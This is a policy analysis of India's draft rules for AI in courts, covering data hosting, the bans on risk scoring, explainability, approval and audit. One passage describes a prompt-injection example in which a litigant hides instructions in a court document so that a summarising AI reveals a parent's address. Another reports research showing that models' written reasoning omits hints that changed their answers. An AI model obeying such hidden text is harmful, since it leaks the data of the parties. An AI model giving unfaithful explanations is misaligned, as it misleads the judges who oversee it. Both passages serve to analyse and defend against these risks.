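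That would not always require consent. Section 7 lets the State and its bodies process personal data to perform a legal function, and a court might argue that developing AI tools is part of its administration. A contractor that used the file for its own products would have a much weaker case, because it would not be performing a judicial or other State function.

The Data Protection Board could investigate a complaint about a court's poor security, but enforcement would be awkward. The central government appoints the Board's members for two-year terms and can reappoint them, so judges may object to the Board fining a court that regularly hears cases against the government.

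Mishra and colleagues recommend replacing "sensitive judicial data" with "sensitive personal data or information", the term in section 43A of the Information Technology Act. This would not work for long, because the data protection Act will repeal section 43A in May 2027. The new term would also leave out confidential material that is not about a person, such as a company's trade secrets.

### Foreign companies and sovereign hosting

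SCAORA objects to AI infrastructure controlled by foreign technology companies and wants court data to stay on sovereign infrastructure, according to LiveLaw. The concern is reasonable, because US law can require an American company to hand over data it controls even if the server is in Mumbai. A foreign supplier might also withdraw a service the courts depend on.

"Sovereign cloud" could mean that the servers are in India, that an Indian company runs them or that the government does. An American company's data centre in Mumbai would meet only the first definition, so it would not remove SCAORA's concern.

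DSCI argues that the draft treats physical location as a proxy for security, and would instead require courts to keep ownership of their data, record who accesses it, use strong encryption and control the encryption keys. If the location rule stays, DSCI wants the Apex Body to set certification standards. DSCI is an industry body, and some technology companies would benefit from a looser rule, but its argument has merit because a badly maintained courthouse server may be easier to break into than a well-run commercial cloud.

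Encryption, however, protects data less fully during AI processing than in storage. A court can store an encrypted file with a company that has no key, but an AI model normally needs the readable text to summarise it. The court must then trust whoever controls the computer running the model, unless special hardware hides the text from that operator.

Some attacks work wherever the server is. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that an AI system will read. The father in the custody case could file a document with invisible text telling the software to include the mother's address in its summary. DSCI points out that the draft's definition of cyber security, taken from the Information Technology Act, does not address such attacks, and wants a separate security standard for AI systems.

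Government hosting keeps files away from foreign companies but may put them on computers run by the executive, which is a party to many cases. Mishra and colleagues favour sovereign hosting but object to having current government officials on the Apex Body's Cyber Security Committee, because courts should be separate from the executive. For the same reason, courts should hold the encryption keys and control access even if a government agency maintains the servers.

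### The cost of dedicated court platforms

On 28 November 2026, Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court called for dedicated AI platforms for courts. Bar and Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality* reports her reasoning that courts cannot upload confidential files to public platforms but still need AI tools for research, document review and administration. A week or so earlier, the Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court had also listed data privacy breaches among the risks of AI, as Pratap and Nath reported in *Where can AI tools be put to use in legal field?*

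A dedicated platform would improve confidentiality but not necessarily accuracy. Justice Singh also described a lawyer who relied on ChatGPT to show that a luxury footwear brand was the best known for spiked shoes. When her office changed the prompt, the tool named other companies. The same model on a court's own server could give equally unreliable answers.

Closed systems also cost more to set up. The 53.57 crore rupees budgeted for AI and other new technology would give the Supreme Court and the 25 High Courts about 2 crore each if they shared it equally. A single server with eight high-end AI chips can cost more than that. A shared national platform would be cheaper, but one successful attack could expose files from courts across the country.

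A court that runs AI on its own computers may also get lower-quality results, because companies usually offer their strongest models only through their own clouds or those of their partners. The court would generally have to use a model that anyone can download, or train its own. Such a model may be good enough for transcription and translation, but it could miss an important contradiction in a long case file.

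Courts would also need staff who can install security updates, test new models and notice an intrusion. DSCI questions whether government clouds can handle heavy AI workloads and whether the new AI Secretariats would have enough specialist skill. The Week raises a similar doubt about district courts, many of which lack adequate infrastructure. A small court would probably be safer using a platform that its High Court runs than maintaining its own.

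*AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* reports that NIC, a government agency, developed two of the courts' newer tools: LegRAA, a research assistant for judges, and Digital Courts 2.1, which helps judges dictate orders. Developing tools within the government may reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but these tools may still rely on a foreign company's model or cloud to process case files. The audits of existing tools that SCAORA has requested should therefore cover where each tool sends its data.

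In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI to build a domestic large language model, but no Indian court appears to have announced that it uses a sovereign model for confidential files.

A court can protect its data without waiting for an Indian model by running a downloaded foreign model on its own disconnected server, which sends nothing to the developer. An Indian model on its developer's commercial cloud would still be an external system, and the court would need written authorisation before sending the twins' file there.

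## Risk scores, profiling and systems that cannot be explained

The draft bars courts from using AI to score people for risk, predict their behaviour or monitor them, and no authority may relax these bans. American courts have used risk scores for years, but the benefits have been smaller than supporters predicted. The draft also bans AI that cannot be explained wherever it may materially affect a party's rights. A strict reading of this ban would rule out most modern translation and research tools, including some that Indian courts already use.

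### The bans

Regulation 20(1) of the Supreme Court of India's draft contains four related bans:

- **Risk scoring (clause d):** Courts may not use AI to give a person a number or category that estimates how likely they are to do something in future, such as reoffend or miss a hearing. The clause expressly covers flight risk, bail eligibility and the credibility of parties and witnesses.
- **Opaque systems (clause e):** Courts may not use an "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system in any process that may materially affect a party's rights or personal liberty.
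- **Predicting behaviour (clause f):** AI may not predict, profile or infer the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers.
- **Surveillance (clause g):** AI may not continuously monitor judges, lawyers, litigants or anyone else in connection with court premises or proceedings, unless another law specifically authorises it.

Regulation 16 bans predicting the outcome of a dispute, but this ban is outside regulation 20, so the draft's special remedy for prohibited uses does not cover it.

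Clause (f) closes a loophole in clause (d). If a supplier replaced a score of "8 out of 10" with a paragraph explaining why the accused would probably flee, the paragraph would still predict behaviour without giving a score.

The definition of risk scoring covers only future behaviour, whereas a credibility score estimates whether someone is telling the truth about the past. A judge would probably still apply the ban on risk scoring to credibility scores, because clause (d) names credibility. But software that labelled a witness "nervous" from her face or voice, without scoring her honesty, might fall outside both clauses. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) calls for an express ban on AI that infers emotions or judges credibility from behaviour. The final rules should include this ban, because an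 honest witness may be nervous when a lawyer shouts at her.

Clause (f) may also forbid harmless software. A scheduling tool might learn that one advocate usually asks for an adjournment, and so put a reserve case in the same slot. That is a prediction of a lawyer's behaviour, which the clause appears to ban. National Law University, Jodhpur raises a similar problem with regulation 16, which could cover models of court delays. It would limit that regulation's ban to predictions of liability or legal findings, but clause (f) would still apply to the scheduling tool. Clause (f) would not cover a tool that estimated the average length of property cases, because it predicts nothing about a particular person.

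The surveillance ban has the opposite weakness, a broad exception. Facial recognition at a courthouse gate would be allowed if any law specifically authorised it. The Jodhpur submission points out that the exception does not require the surveillance to be necessary or proportionate, although the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* does.

The draft also does not make clear whether the bans cover scores produced outside the court. Police software might rate an accused man as high risk, and the prosecutor might cite the rating to oppose bail. Clause (d) forbids risk scoring "for any purpose" in court processes, which include bail hearings but not police work, so a judge should probably ignore the rating. The Jodhpur submission would remove the doubt by expressly extending the draft to risk assessment reports that prosecutors or lawyers submit.

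### COMPAS and the debate over fairness

To build a risk score, developers search the records of past defendants for features that were more common among those who later reoffended or missed a hearing. Age and the number of earlier convictions are typical examples. A new defendant who shares these features gets a high score. The score shows how often similar people reoffended, but not whether this defendant will.

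The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that parts of the United States use to rate defendants' risk from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

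The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both sides had their figures broadly right, and they disagreed because they defined fairness differently.

The following invented figures show how this can happen. A score divides 1,000 people in each of two groups into high and low risk.

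| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 300 (60% of 500) | 150 (60% of 250) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Rated low risk and reoffend | 100 (20% of 500) | 150 (20% of 750) |
| Total who reoffend (base rate) | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| **False-positive rate:** share of those who do not reoffend whom the score rated high risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
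| **False-negative rate:** share of those who reoffend whom the score rated low risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is equally calibrated, since a high rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups and a low rating means 20 per cent. But a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as one in group B. This is because more people in group A reoffend, so the score rates more of the group as high risk, and 40 per cent of the people it rates that way would not reoffend.

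Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is the base rate and *v* is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend, then:

false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − false-negative rate)

If *v* is the same for two groups but *p* differs, the groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate unless the score makes no false-positive errors. Better software can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain, someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

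A court could bring the false-positive rates closer together by requiring a higher score before it treats anyone in group A as high risk. But it would then treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group. If the groups were religions or castes, this would be very hard to defend under the Indian Constitution's guarantee of equality.

The base rates may also be misleading. Developers usually cannot observe crime directly, so they count new arrests or charges. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more recorded offences even if they behave like everyone else. A score trained on those records could predict arrests accurately but still exaggerate how much crime the residents commit.

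In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant could not find out how COMPAS had weighed his answers because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Supreme Court Observer reads India's ban as a way of keeping such disputes out of Indian courts.

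### How judges used the scores

Most research on judges' use of risk scores is from before 2025 and concerns simpler software than today's AI. It is useful as history because it shows what happened when courts adopted the scores.

In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score when deciding on pretrial release. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a defendant without money bail if the defendant was black than if the defendant was white, even when the two were similar and had the same moderate score.

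Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores changed individual sentences but did not measurably reduce imprisonment or reoffending overall. One reason was that the software gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, while judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency.

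These results fit the later field trial, in which judges who saw the software's recommendations still used their own judgment. They followed most of the recommendations but made about as many errors as judges without the software.

### Models trained on Indian bail records

There is less evidence from India. In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues trained models on Hindi court documents to predict whether a judge would grant bail. They compared how often a model predicted bail for features associated with Hindus and with Muslims. One simple model, a decision tree, had a gap of 0.237, where zero would mean equal rates.

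This result is a reason for caution about training data, but it does not measure bias among judges, because the gap might partly reflect differences between the cases. Newer models might also behave differently. The model predicted what judges would do, not whether the accused would return for trial, so a court that used such a prediction as advice would repeat its own past decisions, including any unfair ones.

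A model trained on what defendants did after release would avoid that problem, but nobody can observe whether someone the court kept in jail would have fled. If judges released only the wealthier defendants accused of a certain crime, the records would show very little about how poorer ones would have behaved.

The draft has two further rules on bias. Regulation 6 forbids systems that perpetuate or amplify discrimination, including on grounds of caste, religion and economic status, and regulation 14 forbids systems trained on unlawfully collected or "demonstrably biased" data. National Law University, Jodhpur supports auditing court datasets for bias before approval, but warns that a literal reading of regulation 14 could exclude almost every large language model, because nobody can check the history of every web page in the training data. It proposes applying the strict rule only to data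 that courts collect or select for their own systems, and judging general models on test results and their developers' disclosures. This is workable, but the tests would have to cover caste and religion in India, since a model might pass American tests for racial bias and still treat Indian surnames unequally.

### The case against a total ban

Indian judges deciding bail usually consider whether the accused is likely to flee, tamper with evidence or threaten witnesses, so they still have to estimate risk when risk scores are banned. A judge who does this by intuition records no error rate that anyone could examine.

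Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how much software might improve on this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of arrests in New York City. They compared strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases to help estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. In their simulation, an algorithm could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

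Even a fraction of that gain would matter in India. More than 430,000 people, about three-quarters of the country's prisoners, were awaiting trial or its outcome at the end of 2022, according to the National Crime Records Bureau. If some of them are in jail because a judge overestimated the risk of releasing them, a total ban on risk scores would also harm people.

Supporters of the ban can reply that this was a simulation that assumed the algorithm's choices were followed. In Kentucky and Virginia, real judges often departed from the scores, and the gains were much smaller. There is also no comparable result for Indian courts, whose records and reasons for refusing bail are different.

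The evidence of bias among Indian judges is also mixed. *In-group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, by Ash, Asher and colleagues, examined more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 and found that, on average, defendants did no better before a judge who shared their gender or religion. However, this method cannot detect a prejudice that all judges share, and the study mainly concerned outcomes such as acquittal, not bail.

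Even if risk scores were more accurate, most people would still think it unfair to keep an accused man in jail because of what other men did. If the prosecutor alleges that he threatened a witness, he can deny it, produce phone records or question the person who made the claim. He has no comparable answer if the prosecutor says, perhaps correctly, that 60 per cent of men with his age and record reoffend.

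This is a good reason to keep scores out of bail hearings, but it applies equally to scores that do not use AI. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was 67 per cent accurate, about the same as COMPAS at 65 per cent. A clerk could apply such a formula with a printed table, which the draft's definition of AI would probably not cover. The draft may therefore ban a carefully tested model but allow a cruder table that makes the same kind of judgment.

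The Jodhpur submission opposes a blanket ban on risk scoring and argues for rules that depend on the level of risk. But its own classification puts risk scoring in the "unacceptable" category, with punishment for using it, and also prohibits AI bail recommendations. This makes its proposal at least as strict as the draft rules.

Courts can reduce missed hearings without scoring anyone. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found that clearer summons forms and text message reminders in New York City cut missed court dates by 13 to 21 per cent. The draft would allow Indian courts to send reminders to every accused person, because that involves no prediction. The courts could also study closed bail cases for unexplained differences between courts. If such research showed that a score was accurate and fair, the Supreme Court AI Committee could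 propose changing the ban when it reviews the rules under regulation 57.

### What counts as an explanation

The draft defines explainability as an AI system's capacity to give an understandable account of the "reasoning, factors, weightings, and process" behind an output. A judge, court official or litigant must be able to follow the account without specialist technical knowledge. The draft defines a "Black Box" as a system whose internal logic nobody can explain to its users or the people it affects in terms of identifiable rules or factors. According to the draft, such systems typically use deep learning, or neural networks with many layers. Large language models and modern translation software are built this way.

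Three provisions then set different standards:

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Regulation 7(1) and (2) | Every AI system must meet high standards of explainability, and people must be able to understand its decision logic |
| Regulation 7(3) | Opaque systems face "heightened scrutiny" and restrictions in high-risk applications that affect liberty or any lawful right |
| Regulation 20(1)(e) | A complete ban on opaque systems where they may materially affect a party's rights or liberty |

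According to LiveLaw, SCAORA sees an inherent contradiction in requiring explainability while allowing opaque systems under scrutiny. Regulation 7 does contradict itself, since a system that cannot be explained cannot meet the standard it sets for every AI system. But it conflicts less with regulation 20 than it appears to, because courts could apply heightened scrutiny to opaque tools for minor tasks, such as sorting office email, and the complete ban to tools that may affect rights. SCAORA proposes banning black-box systems in high-risk applications, which is close to what regulation 20(1)(e) already does.

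Its more serious argument is that no current generative AI could pass the test. These models produce each word through billions of numerical operations, which nobody can trace in a way that a litigant would understand. According to Bar and Bench, SCAORA believes the models cannot explain their reasoning the way human judges do.

The draft could also be read very differently, because it requires the capacity to "generate a comprehensible account", and a chatbot can always do that. If fluency were enough, even a chatbot that invented its explanation would pass. But the account must be of the process by which the system "arrived at" its output, which suggests that it has to be true. Whether a chatbot passes therefore depends on whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

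### Do models give their real reasons?

An AI model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it computed that answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

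In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time.

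A court tool could fail in the same way. If a case file contained a note saying that a senior judge preferred one result, the note might influence the tool's recommendation while the written reasons cited only statutes and precedents. The judge using the tool could not detect that influence from the written reasons.

Other results are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and whether B is further south than A. It measured how often models gave contradictory answers and justified both. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact rates matter less than the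 finding that a good explanation is not necessarily honest.

Separate software that tries to explain a model from outside is not a complete solution either. *Beyond Explainability* (2025), which argues for testing and validating AI, cites research showing that many such methods are unreliable or misleading. A poor explanation can do harm by making people more confident in a flawed model.

Judges' stated reasons are not always their real ones either. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues that most decisions made with generative AI can already be explained about as well as human ones. It separates explaining the model from explaining the data and process behind a decision. This distinction is useful for courts because they can record which documents they gave the model, what they asked for and who checked the result, even if nobody can explain how the model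 chose a word.

But even if a model's explanations were as good as a person's, its recommendation about someone's rights would not be as legitimate as a judge's decision. A judge must hear both sides, and a party can ask the judge to reconsider a point.

### Would translation and research tools fail too?

Read strictly, the draft rules would probably ban some AI translation tools. Suppose a court uses AI to translate a prisoner's handwritten bail application from Tamil into English. The software cannot accurately explain why it chose each word, and a wrong translation could keep the prisoner in jail, so Regulation 20(1)(e) would ban the tool. Regulation 19 permits translation, but the prohibitions override it.

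The drafters can hardly have intended this, and the ambiguous wording may allow courts to avoid it. The phrase "that may materially affect" could refer to either the AI system or the court process. If it refers to the system, a court could argue that a translation checked by a person does not itself materially affect anyone's rights. If it refers to the process, every AI tool used in a bail hearing would have to be explainable.

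National Law University, Jodhpur proposes a tiered test. Systems that directly affect judicial outcomes or liberty would have to be fully explainable. For translation and screening electronic filings, a court could rely on documentation of the training data, proof of reliability and tools that estimate what influenced a particular result. SFLC.in likewise criticises the draft for not classifying AI systems by risk.

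Tiers would help, but sorting tools by task can understate the stakes. Screening filings could be classed as minor, for example, even though some filings are habeas corpus petitions. The Jodhpur submission is also inconsistent, because it separately recommends banning unexplainable AI that influences "judicial processes or public confidence" from any judicial or administrative function. That ban could bring back the strict rule for the same translation tools.

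A better test would be whether a person can check the output without understanding the software. A translator can compare a translation with the original, and a clerk can compare a transcript with the recording. Courts could safely use opaque software for these tasks if someone checked the output.

A judge can read every precedent that a legal research tool finds, but cannot see the ones it missed. Courts could measure how many it misses by testing it on old cases where experts already know the relevant precedents. A risk score is the hardest output to check, because the behaviour it predicts has not happened by the time of the bail hearing. Regulation 20(1)(e) could therefore exempt tools whose output a named person has verified against an independent source, and keep the ban for outputs that nobody can verify that way.

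### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act regulates most judicial AI instead of banning it. Any AI is high-risk under the Act if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to particular facts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). The lawmakers' reasons include possible bias, errors and opacity (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 61*). Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how their systems work, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

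These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including judicial ones, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Act's original list of prohibited practices has applied since February 2025.

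Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that one of those prohibitions, on crime prediction, covers only individual assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending if it also relies on other information, but the Act treats such software as high-risk. A tool like COMPAS could therefore be lawful in Europe with safeguards, while no Indian court could use it.

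The European Commission's examples for courts, in AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, draw finer distinctions than the Indian draft.

| Tool | India's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts of a case | Possible with written approval and a judge's independent evaluation, if explainable | High-risk |
| Chooses precedents by analysing the facts | Permitted with approval, if explainable | High-risk |
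| Searches a case-law database by keyword | Permitted with approval | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Permitted with approval, and an officer must certify the transcript | Not high-risk |
| Estimates whether an accused person will reoffend | Banned | High-risk, or banned if based solely on profiling or personality |

The two research tools show the advantage of the EU's method. Both find precedents, but the EU applies stricter rules to the one that also analyses the facts, because that analysis influences how a judge sees the case. The Indian draft lists all legal research together.

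The Indian draft is stricter on transcription. The Commission recognises that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights, but places transcription outside the high-risk category because the software does not analyse the evidence. The Indian draft would require an officer to certify each transcript, which would probably protect a misquoted witness better.

Under article 86 of the EU Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Indian draft creates no separate right of this kind, as Supreme Court Observer points out. Regulation 7 requires AI systems to be explained to the parties only "where appropriate", and does not specify who decides when an explanation is appropriate.

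## Approval, audit and incident reporting

The draft would require an impact assessment before a court approves an AI tool, a yearly audit afterwards and a record of the tool's errors. Court staff would run the audits, although many courts lack the technical skill to do so. The draft also favours adoption, so a court that refuses a tool would have to give written reasons. Courts have a backlog of more than 50 million cases, which supporters of adoption can cite, but vacant judgeships probably contribute more to it than a lack of software does.

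### The institutions

Under the Supreme Court of India's draft, one national body sets minimum standards, a committee of judges in each High Court approves tools, and a secretariat under each committee supervises them day to day.

| Body | Members | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Apex Body | Six judges and at least six others, including a government official, an advocate and experts in finance and cyber security | Sets minimum standards for all courts, approves AI systems, publishes a yearly report |
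| Judicial Committee | Judicial officers, registry staff and others | Develops tools to assist in adjudication; a sub-committee proposes procedural rules |
| Technical Committee | AI researchers, computer scientists and data scientists | Follows new AI technology and assesses its risks |
| Committee on Infrastructure and Finance | Experts in computing, procurement and finance | Oversees equipment, budgets and spending |
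| Case and Data Management Committee | Judicial officers, registry staff and data experts | Develops tools that fit the courts' existing case management systems |
| Cyber Security Committee | Security experts, including government officials | Monitors threats and recommends protection |
| Centre of Research and Excellence on AI (CoRE-AI) | Judges, lawyers, technical experts and academics | Researches AI in courts and evaluates tools |
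| AI Committee, in the Supreme Court and each High Court | At least three judges and members of the secretariat | Approves tools, monitors compliance, directs audits |
| AI Secretariat, one for each AI Committee | An officer of district judge rank as head, with officers and experts | Supervises tests, carries out audits, records incidents, grants fast-track approval |

With 25 High Courts, the structure would have 59 bodies, not counting the separate authorities for verifying AI-generated content. SCAORA called the structure excessively bureaucratic because its committees and approval mechanisms overlap, according to Bar and Bench.

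The overlap between the Apex Body and the AI Committees matters most for approvals. The draft's definitions make the Apex Body the approving authority at the Supreme Court, but regulation 33 also lets that court's AI Committee approve tools. A company with a High Court's approval probably does not need national approval too, even though regulation 24 gives the Apex Body a general power to approve AI systems for court use, because the definitions leave the decision to the High Court's AI Committee.

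The Apex Body is meant to be "permanent, full-time", but at least eight of its members, including the six judges, would hold another office. Its five committees can only make recommendations. If the Technical Committee supported a tool and the Cyber Security Committee opposed it, the Apex Body would not have to explain its choice. National Law University, Jodhpur, wants written reasons in such cases and whenever the Apex Body accepts or rejects CoRE-AI's research recommendations.

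### A transcription tool, from approval to failure

Suppose a company offers a district court software that transcribes witnesses' evidence. The High Court's AI Committee would have to approve both the company and the tool in writing. It would first examine the company's technical ability, legal compliance, ethical standards, data security and finances. For the tool, regulation 35 requires a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment, which must cover at least:

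- the tool's purpose, design and functioning
- the source and quality of its training data
- the risks of bias, error, hallucination and misuse
- cyber security and data protection
- explainability and human review
- procedures for reporting incidents and redressing harm

The draft does not specify who writes the assessment. The company selling the software knows it best but also wants the contract, so National Law University, Jodhpur recommends that CoRE-AI or outside experts review the assessments of high-risk tools. The assessment should also give error rates for the languages and accents of the district where the tool will be used, because a good national average could hide poor results for speakers of a local dialect.

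Regulation 36 lets the AI Committee order a trial of a tool in an isolated environment, where it cannot affect the court's systems and nobody may use its output in a real case. To test transcription software, staff could read old testimony aloud and compare the software's transcripts with the originals. The trial is optional, though National Law University, Jodhpur would make it compulsory for high-risk tools. It would be worth doing for transcription software, because it costs little and the transcripts will form part of the evidence.

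If the AI Committee approves the tool, the court records the tool's purpose, supplier, approval date, conditions and assessment in its AI Register. The court may use it only for the approved purpose. Using the same software for another task, such as summarising testimony, would need separate approval.

Eight months later, the company updates the software, and it starts to write "fifty" for "fifteen" in some statements. One transcript places a witness to a robbery fifty metres away instead of fifteen. The officer who certifies transcripts misses the mistake, but the prosecutor notices it.

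The error is an "AI Incident" even if no judgment has relied on the transcript, because the definition includes a substantial risk of harm to a person or infringement of a right. Under regulation 39, the supervising officer must report it to the AI Secretariat immediately. The Secretariat must then start remedial measures, inform the AI Committee and record the cause and consequences in its incident database. It must also send its findings to the other High Courts' secretariats and the Apex Body, so that courts with the same software can check their own transcripts.

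The process is weakest at the first report, because the supervising officer may be the person who certified the false transcript and would then have to admit the error. Regulation 39 gives the prosecutor no way to report the error directly. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes an online complaints portal with deadlines, which would help. It also proposes three levels of severity, so that an error affecting someone's liberty gets a faster response than a technical fault with no legal consequences.

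The draft does not expressly require anyone to recheck earlier transcripts or tell the parties in those cases. It should require both when a tool has corrupted evidence, since courts may already have convicted or acquitted people based on wrong numbers.

The AI Committee could probably suspend the tool as a remedial measure. Under regulation 42, the Secretariat must then activate a fall-back plan and notify the AI Committee within 24 hours. The deadline appears to cover only the notice, and DSCI reads it the same way. The court would need stenographers the next morning, so the plan will work only if the court has kept enough of them. Regulation 42 requires periodic tests of the plan, which should reveal any shortage.

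The High Court would include the incident in its Annual Transparency Report and publish the report on its website. Regulation 45 requires this report from High Courts, tribunals and commissions, but not from the Supreme Court. Regulation 42 requires only High Courts to have a fall-back plan. Both omissions of the Supreme Court may be drafting mistakes, since it uses more AI tools than most of the courts below it.

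### The fast track and the tools already in use

The transcription tool could not use the fast track, because it handles parties' personal data and records evidence. Software that sorts requests for building repairs could use it if the Appropriate Authority had already approved a similar tool, and the Secretariat would then decide within thirty days.

Regulation 35 requires an impact assessment only before the Appropriate Authority approves a tool, so a fast-track tool apparently needs none. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes requiring a preliminary assessment and limiting the fast track to low-risk tools. As a useful safeguard, the draft requires the Secretariat to compare the new tool with one that the Appropriate Authority approved, so the Secretariat cannot use one fast-track approval to justify the next.

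Courts could keep using their existing AI tools while the Secretariat reviews them during the first year. A court that already transcribes testimony with AI could therefore continue for months before anyone checked whether the tool complied. SCAORA's proposal to audit existing tools before the rules start would prevent this at the Supreme Court. National Law University, Jodhpur, considers the one-year period practical because stopping every tool at once would disrupt court services.

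The Secretariats could reduce the risk by reviewing tools that record evidence or screen urgent filings first, and website assistants later. The draft sets no order of priority and no deadline for dealing with a tool that fails the review. The standard format for impact assessments may also take six months to appear, which would leave only half the year to use it in reviews.

### Innovation over restraint

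Regulation 16 directs courts to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delay or makes administration more efficient. The presumption favours responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise". A court that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons, and the restriction must go no further than the problem requires. If the transcription tool worked well in Hindi but badly in a local dialect, the AI Committee would probably have to allow it for Hindi.

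Regulation 17 is headed "Innovation over Restraint", but its text is milder. It favours adoption over restraint only when "all other things" are equal, and it requires courts to eliminate or minimise potential harm. A court with good evidence that a tool is inaccurate could therefore refuse it. When there is little evidence either way, it is unclear who must prove what. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the supplier must first show a benefit, but "unless proved otherwise" suggests that opponents must show harm.

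SCAORA would instead emphasise precaution and a phased rollout. Starting in a few courtrooms would limit the damage from an error like the one in the transcripts. But press accounts of SCAORA's submission include no test for when safeguards are adequate, so its proposed pause on tools that directly affect litigants could last indefinitely. Waiting also harms some litigants, such as a tenant who cannot read the English judgment in her own case.

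### The backlog

The main argument for quick adoption is delay. Thyagarajan, in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, reported these official figures in July 2026:

| Courts | Pending cases | Pending for more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| District and subordinate courts | 49.8 million | 81,275 |
| High Courts | 6.38 million | 80,634 |
| Supreme Court | 95,936 | 26 |

About 56.3 million cases were pending in total. A quarter of those in the High Courts were more than ten years old. *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the total had passed 58 million by mid-November, though the two counts may use different methods.

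These totals are hard to reconcile with the government's statement, in an August factsheet, that courts consistently dispose of more cases each year than people file (IANS, *e-Courts Mission Mode Project speeds up disposal of cases*, 2026). If so, the backlog should be shrinking. On 26 November, President Droupadi Murmu said the number of pending cases remained a major challenge despite efforts that included technology (The New Indian Express, *Huge number of pending cases remains major challenge for justice delivery system*, 2026).

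AI can probably help courts resolve more cases. In the Pakistani experiment with a chatbot for trial judges, districts at the median level of participation resolved 6.3 per cent more cases. But India also lacks judges. Mohanty reports that nearly a quarter of judges' posts in the High Courts and district courts are vacant, more than 7,300 of them in the district courts, although the article's summary gives 2,000 for the lower courts. S.R. Singh, a retired High Court judge, told Mohanty that the authorities start to fill a post only after the judge retires, and that filling it can take up to three years.

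An invented example shows how the two remedies compare. A court with three judges and one vacancy has 1,000 pending cases, receives 400 new ones a year and decides 400.

- If AI raises output by 6.3 per cent, the court decides about 25 more cases a year and clears the backlog in about 40 years.
- If a fourth judge works at the same pace as the others, the court decides about 133 more cases a year and clears the backlog in seven and a half years.

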